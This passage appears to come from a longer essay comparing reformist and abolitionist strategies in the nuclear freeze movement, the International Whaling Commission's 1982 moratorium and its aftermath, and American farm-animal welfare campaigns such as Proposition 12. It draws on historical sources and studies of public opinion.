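In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer thinks fatigue is too simple an explanation for the decline. He argues that protest falls off when institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. By 1984 Congress had debated the freeze, a major party had adopted it, and the president was talking about peace. People could more easily justify staying home than in 1982, although military spending was still rising and the new missiles were in Europe.

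In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, to form an organisation now called Peace Action. SANE dated from 1957 and had been the main moderate group in the earlier campaign against nuclear tests. It had already survived one collapse, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. Unlike the schisms of 1840 and 1898, the merger brought together two declining organisations with similar aims. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* describes a survey of American peace groups in 1988 and 1992, which found them moving away from the freeze's view of the problem as a matter between the United States and the Soviet Union, a view that lost much of its meaning once the Soviet Union was gone.

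### Did the freeze change policy?

In 1987, the year of the merger, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20 and the American missiles that NATO had just deployed. A treaty to cut strategic weapons followed in 1991. Governments began to do some of what the movement had asked for after it had dropped out of public view, and scholars disagree about how much of the change it caused.

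Wittner argues that the movement influenced both governments, and he regards the treaties as its victory. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and he said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

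The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also found, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest had pushed American presidents towards arms control. The book includes Gergen's remark about the dagger, which is useful evidence because Gergen was an opponent with no reason to flatter the movement.

Meyer starts from the same facts. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) he uses the freeze to explain how American institutions cope with dissident movements, drawing on James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution. Campaigners could easily find a senator to sponsor their resolution and a party to adopt their slogan, but each new sponsor had reasons to soften the demand, and each sign of progress made the next demonstration look less urgent. Officials also use arms talks to manage opposition at home. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground,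 the protests faded and the number of tests rose. Meyer concludes that arms control has sometimes protected the arms race from the people who wanted to end it. Cobbe had feared a similar effect from a successful bill in 1876.

Meyer doesn't think the freeze failed. He believes it pushed the Reagan administration back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War. He and Wittner disagree largely about what counts as success. Wittner writes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, when, he says, the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. That is too generous, since the US Navy kept deploying new Trident II missiles at sea through the 1990s. Meyer calls the gains of such movements "modest wins" and warns against judging them by their largest demands.

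The timing of Reagan's arms control decisions suggests that protest influenced them, but not always protest by the American freeze campaign. Reagan had committed to talks on the missiles in Europe by May 1981, when the campaign had only just held its first conference. The History News Network attributes this mainly to pressure from West Germany and other allies, whose voters were turning against the missiles. The case that the freeze influenced Reagan is much stronger for his proposal for strategic arms reductions, which came in May 1982, between the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution and the New York rally.

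Opponents of the freeze explain the treaty of 1987 differently. Warrior Maven argues that a freeze at the start of the decade would have left the SS-20s in place and kept the American missiles out, leaving Moscow no reason to give up anything. This is a fair objection to a lasting freeze, and it suggests that the movement may have been lucky to lose. But the objection holds only if the later reductions depended on the new missiles. The Soviet Union refused to trade away the SS-20s when the American missiles arrived in 1983, and agreed only after Gorbachev took power. He could bargain for the removal of the American missiles, and the Western protests made it easier for him to believe that the West would reciprocate his concessions, but nobody can say which mattered more.

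The easiest claim to defend is that the movement changed what a president could say about nuclear war and made serious negotiations begin sooner. It had less effect on particular weapons. Congress eventually limited the MX to 50 missiles in silos, half the number the Scowcroft Commission had recommended. Meyer attributes such reductions partly to campaigns that had wanted to abolish the weapons.

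Arms-control groups have since returned to Forsberg's formula. In June 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) asked the United States and the other eight nuclear-armed states for "a mutual and verifiable halt" to developing and deploying more nuclear weapons. A halt on those terms would need many more governments to agree than the two Forsberg had in mind.

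## The whaling moratorium: a temporary ban kept by people who want a permanent one

Opponents of whaling won the kind of halt that the freeze campaign never did. On 23 July 1982, six weeks after the New York rally, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling everywhere. Governments had created the Commission in 1946 to manage whaling, but had managed it badly. Whalers had killed almost three million great whales since the start of the century, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling*.

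The Commission had been rejecting proposals for a moratorium since 1972. It did so again in 1981 despite a personal appeal from Ronald Reagan, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Whaling panel rejects Reagan appeal for ban* (1981). A year later, 25 countries voted for the ban and 7 against, with 5 abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

### What the Commission agreed to

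The International Whaling Commission keeps its catch limits in a Schedule attached to its treaty, and any change to the Schedule needs a three-quarters vote (California Coastal Commission, 2010). The moratorium would have failed if two of the 25 members that voted for it had voted against it.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* added paragraph 10(e), which set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1986 season "and thereafter". The Commission would keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess how the ban had affected whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

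The paragraph committed the Commission to an assessment and a discussion, but not to any result. It did not specify how many whales were enough for hunting to resume, and it did not oblige anyone to vote for hunting once there were enough. Lifting the ban would also take three-quarters of the votes, so supporters of a permanent ban could keep it in place with just over a quarter.

The ban also had gaps. A government that filed a formal objection was not bound by it, and Norway filed one. Governments could still license whaling for research, as Japan did, and sell the meat. Indigenous hunters in places such as Greenland and Alaska kept their own quotas.

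Supporters of the ban had different reasons for voting for it. The conservationists who lobbied the International Whaling Commission in 1981 argued that nobody knew enough about whale numbers to set safe limits. Someone who held only that view could accept managed hunting once stocks had recovered and the counting had improved. Others thought it wrong to kill whales for profit at all, however large the stock, mainly because of the cruelty. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as reasons for the decision.

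Reformists and abolitionists could thus vote for the same paragraph, just as Quakers and nuclear strategists signed the same freeze petition. Unlike the nuclear freeze, the whaling halt took effect, and the Commission had set a date to reconsider it.

### The Revised Management Procedure

The Commission's Scientific Committee spent years designing a safer way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. Its formula, the Catch Limit Algorithm, uses estimates of a whale population's present size from surveys at sea and a record of how many whales people have killed. From these it estimates how far the population has recovered towards its size before hunting began, and then sets a limit. Uncertain estimates lead to lower limits.

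Under the procedure, nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54 percent of its original size. For larger populations, catch limits would be low enough to let numbers climb above 70 percent of that size, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*.

In a 1998 resolution, the International Whaling Commission agreed to treat the algorithm's result as a limit on all whale deaths caused by people, including those in fishing nets and collisions with ships. If the algorithm allowed 100 deaths a year and nets and ships killed 15 whales, whalers could take 85.

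The scientists had nearly supplied what the 1982 decision called for. At its 1992 meeting in Glasgow, the Commission accepted a draft of the procedure. Sixteen of the 28 countries present voted for a compromise resolution on the framework for quotas and eleven abstained, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Only Norway voted against, because it wanted the moratorium to end immediately. The following year in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the finished procedure, although the Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended it.

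Philip Hammond, a British biologist, resigned as chairman of the committee. He wrote that the Commission had treated its scientists' unanimous advice "with contempt", and he told The Independent that the reasons were political. A reader replied in the newspaper's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its computer simulations were supposed to show. The request for outside checking was fair, but the Commission had appointed the committee to advise it on such questions.

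In 1994 the Commission adopted the procedure after all, under strong American pressure, and created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean at the same meeting. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) said the moratorium might end in less than a year.

The procedure for setting catch limits still lacked rules on enforcement. The Commission wanted it to be part of a Revised Management Scheme, with inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to their quotas. Hansard (1995) records a British minister telling Parliament that there had been little progress. In its annual report, the International Whaling Commission (1999) confirmed that it had endorsed the procedure but would not consider limits above zero until it had settled inspection and several other matters, and its members never agreed on them.

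Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, without waiting for the ban to be lifted. Iceland followed in 2006. Japan continued to hunt under research permits.

### The compromise of 2010

By the late 2000s, three members of the International Whaling Commission were still whaling despite its ban and setting their own catch limits. In April 2010 the Commission's Chair and Vice-Chair circulated a draft agreement, the *Proposed Consensus Decision to Improve the Conservation of Whales* (2010).

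The draft's terms would have lasted ten years. The moratorium would have stayed in the Schedule, but a new chapter would have overridden it for countries that were already whaling. Those countries would have suspended their objections and research permits and accepted catch limits from the Commission. In the Antarctic, Japan could have taken 400 minke whales a season for five seasons and 200 for the next five, plus a few fin whales. With the North Pacific limits included, Japan's total would have been about 630 whales a year at first and about 430 by the end. Iceland could have taken 80 fin whales a year off its west coast. The Chair and Vice-Chair described the numbers as examples and predicted that everyone, including themselves, would dislike them.

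The draft also included the enforcement measures that the Commission had failed to agree on in the 1990s. International observers would have monitored the whaling, and satellites would have tracked the ships. Governments would have kept a DNA register of every whale sold, so that inspectors could match meat in a market to a legal catch. A country that exceeded its limit would have had its next season's quota reduced by the excess.

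Environmental groups split over the plan:

| Group | Position in June 2010 |
|---|---|
| WWF, Greenpeace, Pew Environment Group | Rejected the draft as written but would consider a deal that met six conditions |
| International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) | Refused any commercial whaling |
| Whale and Dolphin Conservation Society | Refused any commercial whaling |
| World Society for the Protection of Animals | Opposed the plan as a revival of a dying industry |
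| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) | Opposed the plan and defended the ban |

The six conditions included an end to whaling in the Southern Ocean, to trade in whale products, to hunting of threatened populations and to quotas that countries set for themselves. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Seeks Landmark Conservation Solutions at Historic International Whaling Commission Meeting* (2010) expressed hope for a "peace treaty" for whales.

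Greenpeace had trouble explaining its position. Mail & Guardian's *Greenpeace gives conditional support to whaling plan* (2010) reported that the three groups would accept renewed commercial whaling on these terms. In *Why Greenpeace won't compromise on commercial whaling*, the Greenpeace campaigner Willie (2010) answered that Greenpeace aimed to end all commercial whaling. But one of his six conditions set terms for "interim quotas", so Greenpeace was evidently prepared to discuss some legal catches before then. It argued that the Commission had to get control of whaling before it could enforce the ban. Lord Shaftesbury had defended the vivisection Act of 1876 in much the same way, as an imperfect law that campaigners could build on.

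The groups that refused thought a deal would reward the three countries for ignoring the ban. The Whale and Dolphin Conservation Society asked what message this would send to South Korea, which used to hunt whales too. IFAW objected to commercial whaling itself. Its British director told McCarthy (2010), in *The secret talks that threaten two decades of whale conservation*, that it was "cruel and unnecessary", an objection that putting observers on ships could not have met.

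They also disputed the plan's numbers. The World Society for the Protection of Animals calculated that the plan could allow almost 13,000 kills in ten years, or about 1,300 a year. McCarthy put recent catches at more than 1,000 a year, with a peak above 2,000 in 2006. By those figures, the plan might have saved few whales, but the two counts may not cover the same hunts.

Governments were just as divided when they met in Agadir, Morocco, that June. The United States and New Zealand backed the package. McCarthy reported that the Americans had first proposed it to protect the quotas of Alaska's indigenous whalers. The European Union decided to oppose any return to commercial whaling, and it had enough members on the Commission, 25 of 88, to block a change to the Schedule. Britain wanted any agreement to lead to a complete phase-out. Japan's commissioner blamed countries that would not accept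 the killing of a single animal, according to The Independent's *Victory for anti-whaling campaigners*.

After two days of closed talks, the Commission postponed the decision. The draft was meant to pass by consensus, so either camp could block it, and the two still disagreed sharply about the Antarctic hunt. The quarrel among environmental groups probably mattered less, since the European governments could have stopped the plan even if every group had supported it.

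In *Controversial whaling proposal fails at global meeting* (2010), IFAW celebrated the defeat of a deal that "would have lived in infamy". WWF was less happy, and its species manager told FiskerForum that Japan's fleet would now keep killing hundreds of whales in the Southern Ocean in the name of science.

### Japan leaves

Japan made a last attempt at a 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, proposing a Sustainable Whaling Committee and new catch limits for stocks that had recovered. The Commission rejected the plan by 41 votes to 27 (The Canary, 2018). Members instead adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity. Eight Latin American governments had submitted the draft (International Whaling Commission, 2018). The declaration did not amend the Schedule, but its supporters had put on record that they did not expect to resume whaling even when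 stocks recovered.

Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. In doing so it gave up the Antarctic hunt, which WWF, Greenpeace and Pew had failed to end by negotiation in 2010.

| Country | Legal position | Limit for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objects to the moratorium | 1,400 minke whales | Whalers usually take far fewer |
| Iceland | Has a reservation against the moratorium | 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales | Whalers had killed 80 fin whales by 9 September |
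| Japan | Left the Commission in 2019 | Up to 412 whales | Hunts only in its own waters |

The figures for Norway and Japan come from WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026), and Iceland's quotas from Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

These numbers give some support to the groups that refused the 2010 plan. Japan's limit is now slightly below what the plan would have allowed it in its final year, and the Commission has not had to legalize any commercial whaling. But Japan spent most of the years in between hunting in the Antarctic, and its ships today carry no international observers of the kind the plan proposed.

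Falling demand may have done more than either strategy to reduce whaling. WAMC reports that Japan eats about 5,000 tons of whale meat a year, down from around 200,000 in the 1960s, and that only 1 or 2 percent of Norwegians eat it regularly. Iceland's whalers stayed in port in 2024 and 2025, partly because the hunt was unprofitable. The Icelandic government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

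Inside the Commission, Antigua and Barbuda has led the attempts to reopen the question. Its 2022 proposal was openly "aimed towards the lifting of the moratorium" (International Whaling Commission, *Draft Resolution for the Implementation of a Conservation and Management Program*, 2022). The 2026 version did not mention the moratorium in its title and, according to ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads*, asked for a task force on how to calculate commercial quotas. Opponents say the motive is Japanese aid, which OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* puts at over $200 million in two decades. Grenada, another Caribbean country that had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day of the meeting in Hobart, Australia (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

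The same meeting again failed to create a sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In 2018 that proposal had won 39 votes to 25, also short of three-quarters. The three-quarters requirement makes it hard both to lift the moratorium and to restrict whaling further.

### Did the opponents of whaling move the condition?

Japan and Norway have long suspected that the majority never intended to accept any answer. On this reading, the majority promised to reconsider the ban once the science was ready, then found a new requirement when it was.

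There is good evidence that some defenders of the moratorium want a permanent ban. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* discusses the catch procedure and the inspection scheme in detail, but it opens by stating that Britain opposes all whaling apart from limited indigenous hunts. British campaign groups went further in a Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024) briefing, which urged the government to reject even a resolution to restart talks on the inspection scheme. Campaigners who refuse to discuss enforcement cannot credibly say that the ban remains because enforcement is missing. IFAW also rejected the 2010 draft, even though it offered observers and DNA checks.

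The other reading is that the demand for enforcement was reasonable and the whaling countries never met it. Even Hammond, who resigned in anger, accepted that adopting his committee's procedure would not end the moratorium, and that the Commission still had to debate observers and humane killing. A scientifically safe limit does not protect whales if whalers can exceed it undetected. Norway and Japan also gave others reason for caution by setting their own quotas during the talks, and in 1992 Norway voted against a framework it might have used.

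Supporters of the ban differed in whether they meant the condition for lifting it. The United States and New Zealand did, and in 2010 they were willing to allow legal catches in exchange for control over whaling. WWF did too, and might have accepted such a deal if Japan had left the Antarctic. Britain and IFAW mostly used the condition as a convenient obstacle, but "bad faith" is too strong a charge because they had never hidden their opposition to whaling. Since a quarter of the votes could keep the ban, the members with the strictest view decided the outcome.

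Opponents of all whaling could easily prolong the 1982 moratorium because its text never settled who would decide when to lift it. The Scientific Committee could calculate how many whales people could kill without depleting a stock, but it could not decide whether inspection was good enough or whether a harpoon was humane. Governments were free to raise such questions after the committee had finished its calculations. The same gap exists in the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

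Japan's government wants to hunt whales, and it now decides for itself whether the conditions for hunting have been met. The Fisheries Agency of Japan publishes catch limits calculated in line with the Revised Management Procedure, together with reviews by outside panels. The procedure is the Commission's own method, but Japan now uses it outside the Commission.

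## Animal rights and the reform of farming since the 1990s

Most people in the countries that voted for the whaling moratorium never ate whale, but nearly all of them eat eggs, milk or meat. Campaigners for farm animals have therefore never come close to a worldwide ban, and much of their work is about how farmers keep the animals. In this movement, an abolitionist wants people to stop using animals altogether, while a "welfarist" works for better treatment and may or may not share that final aim.

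### Francione's case against welfare laws

Gary Francione, an American law professor, set out the abolitionist position in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996). Because the law treats farm animals as property, he argued, a court or legislature deciding whether some kind of suffering is necessary weighs the animal's interests against the owner's, and it generally trusts owners to know what makes their property profitable. Welfare laws therefore tend to forbid only the suffering that earns the owner nothing. For example, requiring slaughterhouses to stun cattle costs the industry little, because stunning reduces injuries to workers and bruising of the meat.

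Francione called people who hoped to reach abolition through such laws "new welfarists". He thought they would fail because farmers would invent new kinds of suffering as fast as the law removed old ones. According to a summary by Rutgers, his university, he also argued that reforms make people more comfortable about exploiting animals.

He did not reject every partial measure. In an article for the *Animal Law Review*, Francione found nothing in the theory of animal rights that rules out step-by-step change through legislatures or courts. His book gives five criteria for an acceptable step:

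- It must prohibit something.
- The prohibited activity must be an essential part of the exploitation.
- The prohibition must respect an interest the animal has apart from its usefulness, such as a hen's interest in moving about whether or not she lays more eggs.
- Nobody may trade that interest away when the benefit to humans looks large enough.
- The measure must not put a supposedly kinder form of exploitation in place of the old one.

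A law that gives hens bigger cages fails this test, while a ban on all experiments on dogs, which British campaigners sought from 1906, comes closer to passing. The criteria resemble Mathiesen's idea of a negative reform, which only takes something away. The fifth criterion is very hard to satisfy in farming, because a farmer who loses one way of keeping hens will normally adopt another.

On his website, Abolitionist Approach, Francione has since defined abolition more strictly, as a position that excludes welfare reform even as a means. He compares abolitionists who support reform to a peace campaigner who advocates war. Reformers often answer that civil rights laws also came in steps. In another post, he replies that those laws settled claims between people whom the law already recognised as persons. The 1823 plans for milder treatment of slaves are a closer parallel to animal welfare laws,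 and they support his argument because they relied on the slaveholders' own assemblies.

### The replies to Francione

Francione and Garner's *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010) sets Francione's argument beside that of Robert Garner, a British political theorist. Garner thinks that animals have a right not to suffer but that human life matters more than animal life, so some uses of animals may be justifiable. In his view, a reform that reduces suffering gives animals part of what people owe them, even if it leads to nothing further. He also points out that British law protects farm animals better than American law, although animals are property in both countries.

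Garner and Francione therefore disagree about the goal as well as the steps toward it. In Abolitionist Approach's *Commentary #22*, Francione objects that Garner never settles whether the right not to suffer covers all suffering or only "unacceptable" suffering. This is a serious problem for Garner because, if the right covers only unacceptable suffering, someone has to decide which human benefits justify the rest, and Francione expects the animals' owners to win that argument.

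Other critics share Francione's goal. The lawyer Steven Wise accepted that pursuing abolition through welfare measures is inconsistent, but in *A Review of Rain Without Thunder* he considered the inconsistency necessary because he saw no other way to end animals' status as property. The philosopher David Sztybel supports laws that reduce suffering in the short term but rejects the label "welfarist". The legal scholar Luis Chiesa, in *Animal Rights Unraveled*, denies that welfare laws delay abolition.

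Francione had also claimed that animal rights campaigners had to water down their demands before lawmakers would take them seriously. Sztybel (2008) offered Austria as a counterexample, since it was one of the first countries to ban battery cages, the stacked wire cages in which most laying hens then lived. The ban shows that a legislature can forbid a profitable practice, but it is weaker evidence that such bans lead to abolition, because Austrians still farm hens for eggs.

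Kazez (2008) criticized Francione more bluntly, noting that he opposed even the American law on humane slaughter and accusing him of wanting animals kept in much worse conditions, partly to bring about abolition sooner. The accusation is unfair to his motives, because he expects such laws to do very little for animals. But if he is wrong about that, animals would suffer more without them.

### The letter to Whole Foods

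In January 2005 the American supermarket chain Whole Foods was drawing up "animal compassionate" standards for the farms that supplied its meat, and setting up a foundation to fund research into kinder methods. Seventeen animal advocacy organisations wrote to thank its chief executive, John Mackey, and expressed "appreciation and support" for a "pioneering initiative". Their letter, reproduced in Humane Myth's *Letter from 17 Animal Advocacy Organizations Endorsing Whole Foods' "Animal Compassionate" Standards* (2005), appeared under the name of Animal Rights International, a group led by the philosopher Peter Singer.

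The trade paper Supermarket News reported that the company posted the letter on its website. One signatory was People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which wants to end all use of animals.

Priscilla Feral, president of Friends of Animals, objected that caring about animals did not mean paying for new ways to raise them before cooking them. She suggested a discount on vegan food. Francione said the letter gave consumers a "green light" to buy the meat. Humane Myth, a site critical of "humane" farming, asked whether advocates who make killing animals more acceptable and profitable have a conflict of interest.

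The complaint that reform makes a practice respectable is stronger here than against most laws, because the letter gave Whole Foods an endorsement it could show to customers without giving the signatories any power to enforce the standards. In the signatories' defence, a large buyer can change conditions on farms without waiting for a legislature, and the letter did not commit them to oppose stricter rules later.

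The dispute did not break up an organisation, as the vivisection quarrel had in 1898, because the critics already had their own groups. But it was still causing resentment a decade later. *Then and Now*, an article on the website of Direct Action Everywhere (2016), a group known for protests in shops and at farms, accuses the signatories of spreading a myth that Whole Foods' suppliers treated animals humanely. It adds that PETA also gave the company an award as the best "animal-friendly retailer".

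### The egg agreement of 2011

The Humane Society of the United States, the country's largest animal protection group, had been campaigning against cages state by state. In 2008 it won Proposition 2 in California, which required farmers to give hens, calves and pregnant pigs room to turn around and stretch. Its main opponent over hens was United Egg Producers, whose members supplied nearly 90 percent of American eggs. On 7 July 2011 the two groups announced that they would jointly ask Congress for a national law. *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare* (Greene and Cowan, 2014) reports that the news stunned the farming world. *Humane Society of the U.S. cuts deal with United Egg Producers* (Animal People, 2011) reports that even the society's own campaign manager, Paul Shapiro, said he would once have dismissed such a prediction.

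The law would have covered 280 million hens. Over 15 to 18 years, farmers would have replaced bare cages with "enriched" ones, which have perches, nest boxes, scratching areas and nearly twice the space for each bird. In return, the Humane Society suspended ballot campaigns in Oregon and Washington, according to AVMA's *Groups want national henhousing law*. United Poultry Concerns' *Agreement Raises Hopes & Fears* quotes a New York Times report that the society also gave up its push for a total ban on cages and agreed to stop undercover investigations at large egg farms unless it learned of especially egregious practices.

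According to WATTAgNet, Gene Gregory, the president of United Egg Producers, told his members that the talks began after he heard that the Humane Society's president, Wayne Pacelle, might be willing to discuss enriched cages. The producers were also afraid of losing more state votes. Humane Farming Association's *Egg Industry Reintroduces Rotten Egg Bill* quotes them as saying, "The alternative is we go cage free."

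The Humane Farming Association, an older group opposed to factory farming, led the opposition to the bill among animal advocates. In its *Senator Feinstein's Egg Bill (S. 3239) Faces Strong Opposition*, the group's director, Bradley Miller, objected that the bill would override state laws such as Proposition 2 and make cages a national standard that no state or public vote could change. The main farmers' federation and the pork and beef lobbies also opposed the bill, and The New York Times' *More Humane Egg Production* criticised them for doing so.

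Miller's point about state laws was the strongest objection to the deal, because it did not depend on a guess about public opinion. Campaigners were later able to shorten the apprenticeship that Parliament imposed on freed slaves in 1833, but the egg bill would have prevented California voters from requiring more than Congress allowed. On the other hand, the bill would have applied in states like Iowa, the biggest egg producer, where citizens cannot put a law on the ballot and the legislature was unlikely to pass one.

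Congress never passed the bill, and in February 2014 the producers stopped lobbying for it. The Humane Farming Association's *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) claimed that the producers had never expected it to pass and had only wanted the Humane Society on record in favour of cages. The association opposed the bill, however, and more than two years of lobbying suggests that the producers did want the law. The statement also predicted that the Humane Society would not revive its ballot campaigns, but the society backed successful ones in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018. Oregon and Washington, which had settled for enriched cages in 2011, passed cage-free laws in 2019. The Humane Society's endorsement of the bill did not entrench cages, though the bill might have done so if it had passed.

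### Proposition 12

Proposition 2 did not specify how much space a hen needed, and egg producers switched to larger cages, which they interpreted as meeting its requirements. The Humane Farming Association had supported the measure, believing it would end the use of cages. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the association fell out with the Humane Society when producers kept using them.

The Humane Society responded with Proposition 12, which Californians approved in November 2018. It first required one square foot of floor space per hen, then cage-free housing from 2022. It also set housing standards for breeding pigs and veal calves. California shops could no longer sell eggs, pork or veal from animals kept in tighter confinement than these standards allowed, even from farms in other states.

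Ballotpedia's *California Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)* lists the Humane Farming Association, PETA and Friends of Animals among the initiative's opponents, alongside the state's egg farmers and the national pork producers. The trade associations did not set up a campaign committee, so the contest was mostly between animal groups. The Humane Society's committee raised $13.31 million, while the opposition had about $570,000 from the political arm of the Humane Farming Association.

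The animal advocates who opposed the measure had different reasons. Miller wanted a stricter reform sooner. CapRadio quotes his view that one square foot for each hen is "the very definition of factory farming", and he argued that Proposition 2, properly enforced, already required more. PETA thought people should stop eating eggs. In Fox News' *California to vote on farm regulations*, Josh Balk of the Humane Society said that "PETA wants California to go egg free, not cage free". The egg and pork producers warned of higher prices and shortages.

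Californians approved Proposition 12 by 62.7 percent to 37.3. Miller may have been right about what Proposition 2 meant, but in ten years his interpretation had not ended the use of cages, and if Proposition 12 had failed, he would still have been arguing for that interpretation. PETA's objection does not depend on these details. But PETA had supported Proposition 2, so its opposition to Proposition 12 ten years later looks more like a change of tactics than a fixed rule against partial measures.

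### Attempts to override it

Pork producers challenged Proposition 12 as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration sued California on a narrower ground, arguing that a 1970 law on egg inspection left states no power to set their own standards for eggs, as Capital Press' *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules* (2025) explains.

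A judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 because the government had not shown that California's rules injured it (Law & Crime, *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*). But in October a federal judge let the challenge continue and allowed California to appeal on the same question (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). In a separate case over pork, a ruling left the meatpacker Triumph Foods with one argument, about an exception for certain slaughterhouses (The New Lede, *Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California's animal welfare law*).

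Congress could override the law more simply. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from applying their confinement rules to meat from elsewhere, and the House put nearly identical language into the farm bill it passed on 30 April 2026. In September the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version, without that provision, by 12 votes to 11. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said afterwards, in KIOW's *Ernst Welcomes Farm Bill Progress, More Work Needed* (2026), that the final bill must include a long-term solution to Proposition 12. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the main American veterinary association backed the override. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society, fought it.

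The two chambers still had not agreed by 30 November, when Republicans had less than three weeks of voting left before Democrats took control of both. Some of the law's defenders were now farmers. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who gets about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California, is quoted in the title of Moynihan (2026), *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*. In Michigan, egg producers spent millions of dollars converting their barns to comply with a similar law. Their association was pleased when a judge threw out a federal suit against the law, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026).

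Once farmers have paid to comply with a costly rule, they defend it because they want competitors to face the same costs, which makes the reform harder to repeal. Francione's theory does not predict this. These farmers are still not allies of abolition. Maxwell wants to keep selling pork and would presumably fight a ban on it.

Some cage-free rules have a weaker legal basis. In Arizona, campaigners proposed a ballot measure in 2021, then compromised with the state's largest egg company, which offered to support a law with a later deadline instead. The legislature did not pass the law, so the Department of Agriculture imposed the rule. KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026) reports that a judge struck the rule down on 2 November 2026 because the legislature had never authorised such a ban.

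### Complacency or momentum

Francione expects people to feel better about eating animals after a reform, while reformers expect them to ask for more. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, tested these predictions on 1,520 American adults. Each read an article about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams. They then answered questions on seven-point scales about banning factory farms, slaughterhouses and all animal farming, and about smaller reforms.

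The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 counts as small.

| Comparison | Opposition to animal farming | Support for further reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Reform article against traffic article | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Cage article against traffic article | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Reform article against cage article | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

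News of reform did not make people complacent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reform article's effect on opposition, compared with the traffic article, ran from a decrease of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.35 on the seven-point scale. Its readers were also less likely than the traffic group to think that farmers treat animals well. However, the article created only slight momentum, and this was for more reforms rather than abolition. An article about the cages themselves did at least as well.

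Having people read one article online is a limited test of the theory, because Francione worries about shoppers who see a reassuring label every week for years. An article about reform also tends to describe the cages that the farmer has given up, which a label does not do.

Evidence on shopping fits both sides. Krystal C (2016), in *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption*, written for the campaign group Mercy For Animals, cites a study by the economist Jayson Lusk, which found that news coverage of Proposition 2 raised demand for cage-free eggs but left total demand for eggs unchanged. Mercy For Animals' own experiment found that people who read about welfare reforms were more likely to say they would eat fewer animal products, but the group had an interest in that result, and people often don't do what they say they will.

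Espinosa and Treich (2021), in *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs*, tested the campaigners' messages instead of the reforms. They recruited people with an average age of 22 at a French university and kept 307 for the analysis. One group read a text that ended by asking them to eat fewer animal products and avoid those from intensive farms. Another read a nearly identical text that asked them to stop eating animal products, and a third read nothing.

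The moderate text reduced people's agreement with ten common justifications for eating meat by 5.2 points out of 100, and the abolitionist text reduced it by 3.4. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants then had the chance to donate to an animal charity, sign two petitions and subscribe to a newsletter on plant-based food. During the single laboratory session, the moderate text had no significant effect on these actions, and the abolitionist one may have reduced them. Espinosa and Treich suggest that some people resist being told what to do even when the argument has changed their minds.

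Results on farms are mixed too. More than a hundred companies, including Unilever and Nestlé, have promised to buy only cage-free eggs. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from under 10 percent in 2014 to roughly 40 percent a decade later. That is a large change in how hens live, but it falls well short of what companies had promised for 2025.

The number of animals killed for food has kept growing. American slaughterhouses killed about 6 billion chickens in 1990 and over 9 billion a year by the early 2020s. Abolitionists can say that thirty years of reform have not reduced the practice, but neither has vegan campaigning over the same period, and the low price of chicken probably explains more of the increase than either approach.

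### Votes on outright bans

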